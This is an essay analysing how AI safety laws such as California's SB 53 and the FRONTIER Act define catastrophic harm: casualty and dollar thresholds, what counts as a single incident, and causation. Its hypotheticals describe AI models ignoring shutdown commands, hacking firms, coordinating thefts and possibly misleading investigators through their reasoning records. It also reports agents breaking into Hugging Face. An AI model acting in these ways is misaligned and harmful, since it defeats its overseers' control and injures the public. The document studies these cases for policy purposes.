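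It is sensible to report a range, with confirmed and probable deaths as the lower bound and excess mortality as the upper bound. Azofeifa, Valencia and colleagues (2021) did this for Covid-19 in *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020*. Researchers can also combine models to depend less on any one of them. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* combines the forecasts of 16 models to estimate how many people would have died without each storm.

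None of these methods shows how an event caused the deaths. GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying in the Six Months* reports that the team that estimated 2,975 deaths said it still needed to find out how the hurricane was involved in them. Under SB 53, someone would also have to show that an AI model materially contributed to the deaths.

### Deaths that come later

Any count needs a time limit. US road safety statistics include deaths within 30 days of a crash. California's homicide law presumes that a killing was not criminal if the victim dies more than three years and a day after the injury, though prosecutors can try to prove otherwise. SB 53 sets no time limit.

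This could make it hard to tell when a developer must report an incident. Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical attack that kills 40 people immediately and seriously injures nobody else, but 20 more die of lung disease over the next year. The attack passes the threshold only at the 51st death. If nothing else about it required a report, the developer's 15 days would presumably start when it discovered that more than 50 people had died, perhaps many months after the attack.

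A long period also brings in unrelated deaths, and the Cato Institute objected on these grounds to the six months used for the 2,975 estimate. It argued that attributing deaths to the hurricane became more arbitrary as the months passed, given that an estimated 77% of the dead were elderly. The concern about time is reasonable, because small errors in the expected number of deaths add up. The age of the dead is a weaker objection, since a good model already allows for the higher death rate among old people and counts only the increase.

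A longer period can also lower the total. Some people who die in a heat wave were so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, so a rise in deaths may be followed by a dip. Weather Underground reports estimates of this effect ranging from 6% to 71%, depending on the heat wave. It suggests that the effect was small after Maria, because the household survey found excess deaths across all age groups. The survey recorded only 38 deaths, so this is weak evidence. But Rivera and Rolke's analysis of death records also shows no clear dip in January or February.

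### Serious injuries

SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, which has some merit. Whether a badly injured person survives depends partly on the nearest hospital, which has little to do with how dangerous the attack was. The same explosion might kill 10 people and injure 50 in a large city, but kill 30 and injure 30 in a remote town, for a total of 60 in both cases. Developers would also find it very hard to forecast deaths and injuries separately.

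A combined count of deaths and serious injuries depends on how "serious" is defined. California's battery law includes concussions and broken bones in its definition of serious bodily injury. A widely used federal definition requires more severe harm, such as a substantial risk of death, extreme pain or a lasting loss of function. Suppose a model sabotages a chemical plant, and the explosion kills 5 people, leaves 20 with life-threatening injuries and gives another 60 concussions or simple fractures. The total is 85 under the California definition and about 25 under the federal one.

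California's SB 53 uses three phrases for injuries and defines none of them. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", two kinds of critical safety incident require "death or bodily injury", and the 24-hour reporting rule applies to a risk of "serious physical injury". Courts often presume that different words in a statute have different meanings, so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" includes severe psychiatric harm because the definition of catastrophic risk omits "bodily" and "physical". It is at least as likely that the Legislature did not intend the phrases to differ in meaning.

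A legislature could instead give injuries less weight than deaths. For many years, Britain's rail industry counted ten major injuries as one death in its safety statistics. By that rule, the explosion's 5 deaths and 20 life-threatening injuries would count as 7 deaths.

### Years of life and health

Public health researchers often count years instead of people. Years of life lost are the years that victims would otherwise have been expected to live. Disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, add the effect of injuries and illness:

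DALYs = (deaths × years lost per death) + (injuries × disability weight × years with the disability).

The disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a condition as bad as death. Suppose 51 people aged 30 each have an injury with a weight of 0.2. If they all recover in a year, they lose about 10 DALYs in total. If the injury lasts for the remaining 50 years of their lives, they lose 510. If they die instead, they lose 2,550. Under SB 53, each case counts as 51 casualties, as long as the injuries are serious.

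Counting years of life lost would also change which attacks were large enough to qualify. An attack that killed 60 nursing home residents who each had five years left to live would take 300 years of life, while one that killed 45 schoolchildren who each had 70 years left would take 3,150. Only the first attack meets SB 53's casualty threshold.

Hurricane Maria would look smaller if measured by years of life lost instead of deaths, because most of its victims were old. Cowan and colleagues found 1,650 additional deaths, of which 1,357 (82%) were among people aged 65 or over. If each of the 2,975 people in the official toll lost ten years of life, the total would be 29,750 years, the same as for 595 people who died at age 30 with 50 years left.

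Counting harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) would treat the murder of an 80-year-old as a smaller harm than the murder of a 20-year-old. Criminal law makes no such distinction, and many people would object to a law that did. Disability weights are also controversial, because they imply that a year with a disability is worth less than a year without one. And a developer that can barely estimate how many people an attack might kill would have to guess their ages and how long the survivors would take to recover. DALYs are useful for comparing diseases with good medical records, but for a legal threshold it would be simpler to keep counting people and define "serious injury" properly.

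### Kinds of economic loss

Newspapers often report the cost of a disaster as one number, but that number may cover different things. Suppose an AI model that nobody is supervising hacks a steel company and destroys two furnaces, which cost $400 million to replace. The company loses $500 million in income while it waits for the new ones. Its customers run out of steel and lose $300 million. Insurers pay the company $250 million, and its shares lose $3 billion in value.

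| Measure | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | The furnaces | $400 million |
| Property damage and business interruption | The furnaces and the company's lost income | $900 million |
| Wider economic loss | All of this and the customers' losses | $1.2 billion |
| Insured loss | The part that insurers pay | $250 million |
| Fall in share value | The drop in what investors will pay for the company | $3 billion |

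Adding these rows together would count some losses twice. The insured loss is the part of the company's loss that its insurer pays. Insurers often have figures early because they have to process claims, but these figures leave out everyone who had no insurance. The fall in share value partly repeats the company's losses, because investors pay less for a company they expect to earn less. It may also reflect panic that disappears within a week.

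Wider economic loss is the hardest to estimate. If a rival steelmaker sells more while the victim's furnaces are out of action, the country loses less than the victim does. Some customers may only postpone their purchases. An estimate made in the first month can therefore be too high, though it can also miss companies that go bankrupt later.

Only the $400 million is clearly "damage to, or loss of, property" under SB 53, so the attack might fall well short of the $1 billion threshold.

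### What counts as lost property

Like SB 53, the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts intangible property and excludes lost equity value. California's whistleblower provisions also exclude lost equity value but don't define property. A court would probably still read the word to include intangible property.

The exclusion covers falls in share prices, but not necessarily the theft of shares. If a model tricked a pension fund into transferring $1.2 billion of shares to a criminal, the fund would have lost the shares themselves. The exclusion also doesn't mention bonds or cryptocurrencies, so it is unclear whether a crash in their prices would count.

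Neither text mentions lost revenue, ransom payments, stolen data or clean-up costs. Two features of SB 53 favour a broad reading. The Legislature asked courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and the act excludes equity, which would be unnecessary if a fall in financial value could never count as a loss of property. But legislators sometimes add exclusions just to reassure people, and this one responded to the bill's opponents. The Legislature could also have written "economic loss" if it meant that.

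Lost revenue is the least likely kind of loss to count as "loss of property" under SB 53. A company that has to close for a month loses income it hoped to earn but didn't yet own. In roughly similar disputes, many businesses claimed for Covid-19 closures under insurance policies that covered "direct physical loss or damage" to property. The California Supreme Court decided in 2024 that the presence of the virus generally did not meet that description. SB 53 doesn't use the words "direct" or "physical", and it includes intangible property, so a court could read it more broadly. A company might argue that it had lost the use of its software. Still, the ordinary meaning of "loss of property" doesn't easily cover sales that never happened.

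The case for counting ransom payments is much stronger. Money is property, and a company that pays a ransom loses it. SB 53 also lists extortion and theft among the things an unsupervised model might do. These crimes often take money without damaging anything, so it would be odd to list them and not count the money. A $1 billion demand that nobody paid would presumably not count.

Stolen data is harder to count as a loss because the victim usually still has the original. If hackers copy a drug company's secret formula, the company can go on making the drug, but the secret may be worth much less once a competitor knows it. A court could call this damage to intangible property, but it would then have to put a price on the secret. An AI company's model weights raise the same problem. Weights that cost $1 billion to train might be worth far more than that to the company, or almost nothing a year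 later when better models are available. Personal records are even less certain, because it is not obvious that medical data counts as the patients' property, or what a leaked diagnosis costs them in dollars. If the hackers delete the data instead of copying it, the loss is much clearer.

Clean-up costs probably count in part. Courts commonly measure damage to property by the cost of repairing it or by how much value it has lost. The cost of rebuilding a wrecked database would fit this approach. A hacked company might also pay investigators, lawyers and a call centre for worried customers, and buy better security for computers the hackers never touched, but this spending doesn't repair damaged property.

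A company's accountants might reasonably put all of these costs into one total, but someone would have to separate them again before comparing them with SB 53's threshold.

### Rich places, poor places and inflation

Dollar totals give more weight to damage in rich places, because property there costs more. If an attack makes 4,000 homes worth $300,000 each permanently uninhabitable, the loss is $1.2 billion. If the homes are worth $30,000 each, the loss is $120 million, although the same number of families lose their homes. The poorer families may also find it harder to recover, since they are less likely to have savings or insurance.

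After Hurricane Maria, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found the highest ratio of recorded to expected deaths, 1.43, in the municipalities with the lowest level of social and economic development. Property is probably cheaper there, so a map of dollar losses could make the most dangerous places look relatively unharmed.

The casualty test counts a person in a poor country the same as one in California, so it does not have this bias. Pricing deaths by the value of a statistical life, which agencies derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, could bring the bias back. A legislature could correct the dollar test by comparing losses with local income. A loss of $1 billion is tiny relative to the US economy, but it is a fifth of a year's output in a country that produces $5 billion. But developers would then need a different threshold for every country their models might affect.

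Inflation gradually lowers the real value of SB 53's damage threshold, which is a fixed sum. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 2035 would buy only what about $744 million bought in 2025. The law would gradually cover smaller losses without legislators deciding that it should. The casualty threshold would not change, so only property damage would become an easier way to meet the law's definition of catastrophe.

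The FRONTIER Act treats inflation as a reason to raise the thresholds that determine which developers it covers, but not its $1 billion harm threshold.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also used a $1 billion threshold for its list of US weather and climate disasters since 1980, but it converted past losses into current prices. A storm that cost $300 million in 1980 therefore qualifies, because that is about $1.1 billion in 2024 prices. Without this adjustment, the number of disasters on the list would rise over time even if the weather and the buildings in its path stayed the same.

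Adjusting for inflation removes the effect of rising prices but not of growing wealth. If developers build twice as many houses along a coast, the same hurricane will do more damage. Digital property is growing too, so even an inflation-adjusted version of SB 53's threshold would probably cover more cyberattacks over time.

The weather list also counts more kinds of loss. It includes physical damage, business interruption and the cost of fighting wildfires, whether or not the losses were insured. It leaves out health care costs and the value of lives lost. A disaster that caused $700 million in property damage and $400 million in lost business could therefore appear on the list, while an AI-run cyberattack with the same losses might not meet SB 53's dollar test.

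NOAA stopped updating the list in May 2025, so the government's version ends with the disasters of 2024. Climate Central, a nonprofit research group, hired the scientist who had led the work and relaunched the list in October 2025. Lawmakers who wanted to adjust the $1 billion threshold for AI could tie it to the Consumer Price Index, which the government still publishes, rather than depend on either version of the list.

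## What counts as one incident caused by a model

Whoever counts deaths and losses must also decide which ones belong to the same incident. Suppose an unsupervised model sabotages two chemical plants on the same morning and kills 30 people at each. The 60 deaths exceed SB 53's casualty threshold if the two attacks count as one incident, but neither attack exceeds it alone.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the definition in California's SB 53 almost word for word, so it also leaves "single incident" undefined. But courts have argued over a very similar phrase for decades, because many insurance policies pay up to a fixed limit for each "occurrence".

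### The World Trade Center

In July 2001, the property developer Larry Silverstein insured the World Trade Center with about two dozen insurers for a total of about $3.5 billion "per occurrence". When hijackers destroyed the towers that September, nobody disputed that the loss was far greater than $3.5 billion. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the two crashes were one occurrence, and up to $7 billion if they were two.

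Almost all of the insurers had issued temporary contracts called binders but no final policy, and the binders did not define "occurrence". According to *Sr Intern. Business Ins. v. World Trade Center* (2006), the courts had to work out what Silverstein and each insurer had meant by the word, across more than thirty contracts.

Some insurers had relied on a form from Silverstein's broker. The form counted all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, however far apart they were in time or place. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), Judge John Walker wrote for a federal appeals court that two crashes sixteen minutes apart, carried out under one coordinated plan, were at the very least a series of similar causes. The three insurers in that part of the case therefore had to pay only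 once.

Another insurer, Travelers, had used its own form, which didn't define "occurrence". Silverstein argued that New York law defined it by the immediate physical cause of the loss, so the attack was two occurrences because two planes had hit two towers. The appeals court found no settled definition in New York law and left the decision to a jury.

In 2004, one jury found that the World Trade Center attack was a single occurrence for insurers that had used the broker's form. That December, another jury found that it was two occurrences for insurers that had not. The second verdict was worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein, according to Pasich (2005) in *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*. The appeals court upheld both verdicts and saw no error in the difference, because the forms "were designed with different interests in mind" (Claims Journal, 2006).

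Business Insurance (2007) gives the final sums. Insurers responsible for $2.41 billion of the cover had to pay once, and insurers responsible for $1.13 billion had to pay up to twice, so the most Silverstein could collect was

$2.41 billion + (2 × $1.13 billion) ≈ $4.7 billion.

He recovered about $4.6 billion, after nearly six years of litigation over how to count an attack whose facts nobody disputed.

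### How courts count

The World Trade Center opinion discusses a 1959 case in which two walls built by the same contractors collapsed 50 minutes apart in heavy rain. A New York court found two accidents, because the walls belonged to separate buildings and nothing showed that one collapse would have flooded both. New York courts now look for the "unfortunate event" that made the insured party liable, rather than an earlier cause such as the rain. Insurance Law Alert's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a later case in which a truck's dump box hit a highway overpass and came loose, starting a series of accidents. The court counted three, although they were related and happened within a short time.

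In the other case, which a federal appeals court decided in 1986, snow brought down two parts of a roof several days apart. The jury had to decide whether the collapses were "a single, continuous event", and found that they were not.

Murray (2009), in *The Law of Describing Accidents*, shows how much the number of occurrences can vary with the test a court uses. He imagines an importer of animal medicines who keeps the warehouse lights off to save electricity, and so sends the wrong drug to each of 12 dealers. Each dealer supplies ten farmers, and many animals die. A court that looked for the proximate cause, the one to which the law assigns responsibility, could choose the lights-off policy and count one occurrence. A court that looked for the acts that made the importer liable would count 12 shipments. A small minority of courts count injuries, which would give 120 occurrences, one for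 each farmer.

Courts have disagreed about as much in real cases. One company mistakenly shipped a toxic flame retardant in place of a livestock feed supplement, and farmers had to destroy tens of thousands of animals. The court counted each wrong shipment separately, though a single labelling mistake had caused them all. This doubled the company's insurance cover to $56 million. Murray also cites a court that treated the installation of defective panelling as one occurrence, and another that counted every sale of defective concrete as a separate occurrence.

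Insurance cases are only a rough guide to SB 53, because the courts were mostly working out what two parties had meant by a contract. They also knew that splitting an accident into several occurrences can get more money to victims. Splitting an AI disaster would instead make each part less likely to exceed the act's threshold. California's instruction to read the act liberally therefore favours grouping harms, but the word "single" must still exclude some groupings.

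### One flaw at many sites

Suppose 30 factories use the same frontier model to run their furnaces. A flaw makes the model ignore commands to shut down once a furnace gets too hot, and over two weeks an explosion at each factory kills two people. Assume that ignoring the commands counts as evading the users' control, so the case fits a listed pathway. Whether it exceeds the casualty threshold depends on the test for what counts as one incident.

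| Test | World Trade Center | The 30 factories |
|---|---|---|
| A series of similar causes | One occurrence, as the court held for the broker's form | One incident with 60 deaths |
| Proximate cause | Probably one, because there was one plan | Probably one incident with 60 deaths |
| The event that creates liability | Open to argument | One incident if that event is the model's release, 30 if it is each explosion |
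| A single, continuous event | A jury could find either one or two | 30 incidents with two deaths each, unless one explosion led to the next |
| Immediate physical cause | Two, as Silverstein argued | 30 incidents with two deaths each |

The table leaves out the test that counts each injury as a separate incident. That test can't be right for SB 53, because no incident could then have more than one casualty.

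The everyday meaning of "a single incident" probably favours 30. Most people would describe explosions in different towns on different days as a series of incidents, even after learning that they had the same cause. But one mistake by one developer would still have caused all the deaths.

Murray would replace all these tests with statistical independence. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other:

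P(B | A) = P(B).

An explosion at one factory is evidence of a flaw in the shared model, so it makes an explosion at another factory more likely. On this approach, the 30 explosions would be one occurrence. Two explosions caused by unrelated faults would be two occurrences. Counting by independence suits AI well, because copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to fail in the same way. But it could also combine every harm that one weakness caused over several years, which is hard to call a single incident. Somebody would also have to estimate the probabilities for a kind of accident that had never happened. Murray lists unforeseen phenomena among the problems with his proposal.

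Copies of a model can also act together, as hundreds of OpenAI agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose 500 copies each steal $3 million from a different bank, $1.5 billion in total. If they exchange messages and follow one plan, they resemble the hijackers, and there is a good case for counting the thefts as one incident. If they never communicate but each finds the same weakness in the banks' software, the thefts are more like the collapse of the two walls in the rain.

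The agents might also run on models from different companies. SB 53 refers to an incident involving "a frontier model", but courts usually read singular words in a statute to include the plural. The act doesn't divide the harm among the models involved. If two companies' models each materially contribute to an attack that kills 60 people, each has contributed to all 60 deaths.

### Harms that are large only in total

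Adding up harms is hardest to justify when each has its own victim, date and circumstances. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI disputes this. Other families filed similar suits that November. Even if courts found OpenAI's models responsible for 60 such deaths, it would be hard to call them a single incident, because each would have followed a separate series of conversations. The deaths would probably not fit a pathway listed in SB 53 either, because the law lists murder but not encouraging suicide, which is a separate crime in California.

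Fraud raises the same difficulty for financial losses. In early 2024, criminals used fake video of company executives to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into transferring about $25 million. More than 40 frauds of that size would be needed to exceed $1 billion. If a different gang carried out each one, they would be separate incidents under almost any test, even if all the gangs used the same model. They would also fall outside the pathway for unsupervised crimes if people ran the schemes, as in the Arup case.

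Courts sometimes combine small losses. JD Supra describes a New York case in which an insurer refused a claim for a series of small losses of metal. The insurer argued that the word "occurrence" in the policy's deductible could never cover a series of related events. The judge disagreed, citing the World Trade Center decision.

A legislature could settle what counts as one incident by wording the law differently. The vetoed SB 1047 covered damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, often combine all the losses from a storm within a fixed period, such as 72 hours. An AI law could similarly combine all the harm from one flaw within 30 days. Like any cut-off, this would produce some odd results, but developers would know which harms to count together.

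There is a reasonable argument for not counting all the deaths a model causes as one incident. Sixty deaths in one morning can overwhelm a city's hospitals and leave no time to fix the model after the first few. If the same deaths are spread over two years, the developer can change the model, provided somebody is looking for a pattern and notices it. Thirty police forces investigating one death each may not realise that they are investigating the same model, and SB 53 would not require the developer to tell them.

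### "Directly caused" and "materially contribute"

Deaths that clearly belong to one incident count only if the model contributed enough to them. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Kasirzadeh quotes it, described a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". The California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act require only that the model "materially contribute".

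Suppose a small group with one trained chemist has been stuck for months on one step in making a nerve agent. A frontier model gives the group expert help with that step, and the group then kills 70 people at a railway station. Investigators conclude that the group would probably have solved the step by itself within two years.

On a strict reading of Anthropic's wording, the model did not cause the attack. People made and released the nerve agent, so the model did not cause the deaths directly, and a similar attack would probably have happened without it. Under SB 53, the model clearly seems to have made a material contribution, because it provided expert-level help with a chemical weapon and got the group past its main obstacle.

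Anthropic can't have meant "directly" so strictly. Kasirzadeh notes that the policy named deliberate misuse as one of the two main sources of catastrophic risk, and in most cases of misuse a person acts on the model's help. The requirement that the harm "wouldn't have occurred without it", which lawyers call a but-for test, is a bigger obstacle.

Some numbers show why. Suppose 60% of groups like this one would succeed without a model and 80% succeed with one. Of every 100 groups that use the model, 80 carry out an attack, and 60 of those would have managed anyway (assuming the model never makes a group less likely to succeed). The chance that any particular attack depended on the model is therefore

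(0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 25%.

If a court required proof that each attack probably would not have happened without the model, the developer would win all 80 cases, even though the model was necessary for 20 of the attacks. But a model that increases the number of successful attacks by a third, from 60 to 80, has surely made a material contribution.

A but-for test also fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If two companies' models each gave the group everything it needed, removing only one of them would not have prevented the attack, so neither model would count as a cause under the test.

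In other cases the but-for test includes too much. For example, attackers might have missed their train and given up if a chatbot had not told them the right platform. The attack would not have occurred without the chatbot, but it would be unreasonable to blame the chatbot for it. Anthropic's definition excludes such cases through the word "directly", and SB 53 excludes them because the help was neither material nor expert-level.

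"Materially contribute" gives more sensible answers in all these cases, but it is vague. The statutes don't specify how much a model must speed up an attack or raise its chance of success. The New York act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, but doesn't say when that argument should succeed. A terrorist is always responsible for a terrorist attack, so that argument alone can't rule out a material contribution from the model.

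### Public information and other software

SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information works a little like a but-for test, because the model made less difference if an attacker could have found the same instructions in a library. But the exclusion applies if the information is available in a "substantially similar form", even if the attacker would not have found or understood it without the model.

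Models rarely just repeat a document. Suppose a model reads 40 published papers, works out which of their methods are compatible, and writes a plan for a novice. The plan is new, even though it contains only public facts. It probably takes a substantially different form from the papers, but a developer might argue that the information was already accessible. Help with a failed experiment differs even more from published material, because it responds to what one person did wrong.

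The exclusion also covers only information that a model outputs. If an unsupervised model breaks into a power company using a technique from a public website, the risk comes from what the model does with the technique, so the attack could still count.

California's exclusion requires the information to be available "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act repeats that exclusion, but it also limits the weapons pathway to "assistance that is not publicly available", without mentioning foundation models. If a rival had already released a model that helps with nerve agents, a developer could argue that such assistance was publicly available. The first company to release a dangerous model would then make it easier for every other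 company to do the same. A court might well reject this argument, but Congress could prevent it by adding the words about foundation models to the weapons pathway.

The exclusion for a model combined with other software applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program uses a frontier model to write reminder messages, and a fault elsewhere in the program shuts down the hospital's ventilators, killing patients. The exclusion would apply because the model had nothing to do with the deaths. If the model had written the faulty code, the exclusion would not obviously apply, but the developer could probably argue that the harm did not occur through any of the listed pathways.

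### Accidents outside the listed pathways

Suppose an airport lets a frontier model direct planes on the ground. The model misjudges a distance and sends one plane into the path of another, killing 60 people. The model directly caused the deaths in one incident, and the death toll exceeds SB 53's threshold. The crash still probably falls outside the law because, like a hospital system's fatal dosing errors, it fits none of the listed pathways.

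The closest pathway is the one for unsupervised crimes. A human controller who made the same mistake through gross negligence might be guilty of manslaughter, but the act doesn't list manslaughter. It lists murder, which generally requires malice. It also omits arson and vandalism, so if a model burned down a $2 billion port without hurting anyone, the fire would count only if the model had also carried out a cyberattack, committed a listed crime or evaded somebody's control.

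SB 53's list of crimes includes conduct that would be murder "if the conduct had been committed by a human". But the same conduct can be murder or an accident, depending on what the person intended, and the law has no settled way to identify a model's intentions. If the airport's model had sent the planes towards each other on purpose, the crash should count. Investigators might have to read the model's records of its own reasoning to tell whether it acted on purpose, and those records may be incomplete or misleading.

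If the crash was an honest error, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report it or to have planned for it in its safety framework.

The gap has a practical justification. Aviation authorities already investigate crashes, and bereaved families can sue over defective products. Without the list, a developer would have to consider every way a customer might use its model badly, whether to design bridges or prescribe drugs, and it knows much less about bridges than an engineering firm. This justification is weaker when the same error turns up in several industries at once. An aviation authority would see only the plane crash and a medical regulator only the wrong prescriptions, and perhaps only the developer could connect them.

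### Combined models and indirect causes

Kasirzadeh's objections about combined models and indirect causes apply to Anthropic's 2023 definition, which had no list of pathways. She argues that several models might each fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk but exceed it together. She cites research suggesting that attackers can combine models that seem safe when tested separately. For example, an attacker might ask a capable model for harmless-looking pieces of a task, then have a weaker model with no safeguards put them together.

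Advanced models could cause harm indirectly by starting an arms race that makes war more likely, or by increasing energy use and so worsening climate change. Her other examples include slow social harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in democratic institutions.

A defender of narrow definitions can reply that without such limits, people could blame AI for almost any disaster. Suppose an overloaded ferry sinks and 80 people drown. The ferry company used one model to write its timetable, an inspector used another to summarise a safety report, and a chatbot recommended the island to half the passengers. If any of these had been different, fewer people might have been on board. If every such link counted, developers would have to assess their models' part in practically everything people do. Officials would also learn very little about the danger of the models from a report to the government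 about the ferry.

Kasirzadeh suggests tools for simulating how models interact and for tracing long chains of causes, but she acknowledges that predicting indirect catastrophes is enormously complex and warns against relying on a simulator as the only safeguard. Her objection to leaving indirect causes out of the definition still stands, but nobody yet has a reliable way to include them.

SB 53 only partly addresses her objections. "Materially contribute" allows for indirect causes, and a developer can't escape the definition merely because another company's model was also involved. But the pathways don't cover the arms race or the climate, and the single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually. The reply about the ferry is a good defence of the pathways and the word "materially", which together already exclude the ferry. It is a much weaker defence of the single-incident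 requirement, which would also exclude 30 explosions caused by one flaw if a court counted them separately.

Combined models are a more practical problem, because SB 53 makes each developer responsible for assessing its own models. A company may not have access to a rival's unreleased model, but it can test its own alongside models that anyone can download. The law does not require such tests, but it allows a developer to include them in its framework.

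## How high the thresholds are set, and on what grounds

People could agree that an attack killed 3,000 people and that an AI model materially contributed to it, but still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. The attack would have caused about 60 times as many casualties as SB 53 requires. But in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic loss as the scale of a global catastrophe, and 3,000 deaths is far below that scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm.

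AI companies have their own definitions in policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. In the table, "casualties" means people killed or seriously injured.

| Date | Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion |
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
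| June 2024 | SB 1047 (vetoed that September) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework | Thousands of casualties | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 casualties | $1 billion |
| July 2025 | SB 53, draft | More than 100 casualties | More than $1 billion |
| Aug 2025 | xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
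| Sept 2025 | SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 casualties | More than $1 billion |
| Sept 2025 | Chin | Several million deaths | No figure |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 casualties | More than $1 billion |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4) | No figure | No figure |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 50 casualties | More than $1 billion |
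| Oct 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 casualties | More than $1 billion |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's limits on state regulation target closely related state statutes, including SB 315 and the California and New York laws.

### From "mass casualties" to 50

The first California bill, SB 1047, set no numerical threshold for casualties. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June, lists four kinds of "critical harm". Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by an autonomous model counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons counted only if it caused mass casualties. The fourth kind was "other grave harms" of comparable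 severity.

A developer could not have told from this wording whether 20 deaths would be enough. Emergency services call an event a mass casualty incident if it overwhelms local resources, and ten badly injured people might do that in a small town. Because the wording had no dollar test, a radioactive "dirty bomb" that made a city centre uninhabitable but killed hardly anyone could have qualified only under the catch-all.

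By July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it, SB 53 set the thresholds at more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June, used the same two figures and the same phrase about money and property. The drafters probably had a common source, though the wording doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

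SB 53 set its dollar threshold at twice that of SB 1047, even though it required much less of developers. One might have expected a lower threshold instead. Writing about a risk of $600 million in damage is a small burden for a company, so a law that mainly requires documents can reasonably cover smaller harms than a law that creates new liability.

By 5 September, the casualty threshold in SB 53 had fallen from 100 to 50. Taken alone, this widened the bill, because a nerve agent attack with 70 casualties would now be large enough. But the definition had become narrower in other ways:

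- The July version covered a model that helped with a cyberattack, even if a person directed it. The September version covered only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.
- The July version included any "serious or violent felony" by a model with limited human intervention. In California, that category includes arson, which the September version left out.
- The July version counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The September version kept only the first two words and "incident".

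Suppose a gang directs a model through an attack on hospital computers, and 120 patients die. The July version would have covered the attack, but the enacted law probably doesn't, even though its casualty threshold is half as high. The July version would also have made it easier to count the month-long hacking campaign as a whole, because the campaign is plainly one course of conduct, though a developer might describe it as six separate attacks.

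Legislators do not seem to have explained publicly why they chose 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main changes that had narrowed the bill since July, but lowering the casualty threshold broadened it. The author's statement in the same document describes the bill's duties without mentioning the figures. The lower number may have been a concession to supporters who were losing a good deal elsewhere in the text, but that is a guess.

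### How the figures spread

After California enacted SB 53, other lawmakers copied its figures. In March 2026, the New York State Legislature replaced the original text of the RAISE Act with one that used California's definition, which removed New York's figure of 100. In June, Anthropic also recommended California's definition, but only in a footnote. The main text of its proposals referred to "significant death, injury, or damage" without giving figures. The FRONTIER Act repeated California's figures in July.

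Anthropic's own draft bill followed in October and used the same two thresholds, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early, private draft that uses language from California's laws.

Three of these four texts follow the first in using 50, and why the first uses 50 is unknown. The four texts are therefore not four independent judgments that 50 is the right number.

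In the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the figures also help determine when the government may block a model. Setting the threshold too low in a disclosure law such as SB 53 makes companies write some unnecessary pages, but setting it too low for blocking a model may deprive hospitals and businesses of a tool they rely on. If the blocking threshold is too high, officials may have to leave a dangerous model running. Both bills also require the risk to be imminent, which makes up for some of this difference in consequences. But a number that works well for disclosure could still be wrong for an emergency power, so using it for both should require a justification.

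### Company definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic originally set their thresholds much higher than lawmakers did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" on almost the same scale as Anthropic's 2023 policy. OpenAI counted grave injuries as well as deaths. It also used the term "economic damage" rather than property damage, so lost business would presumably count.

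xAI's framework of August 2025 was closer to the laws. It referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Meta's framework of February 2025 described catastrophic outcomes in words and gave no figure.

Anthropic has since dropped its numerical thresholds. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the very worst harm that advanced AI might do. The policy's examples are threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization" of systems that the whole world depends on. If a law such as SB 53 sets specific thresholds, the company deals with them in separate compliance documents.

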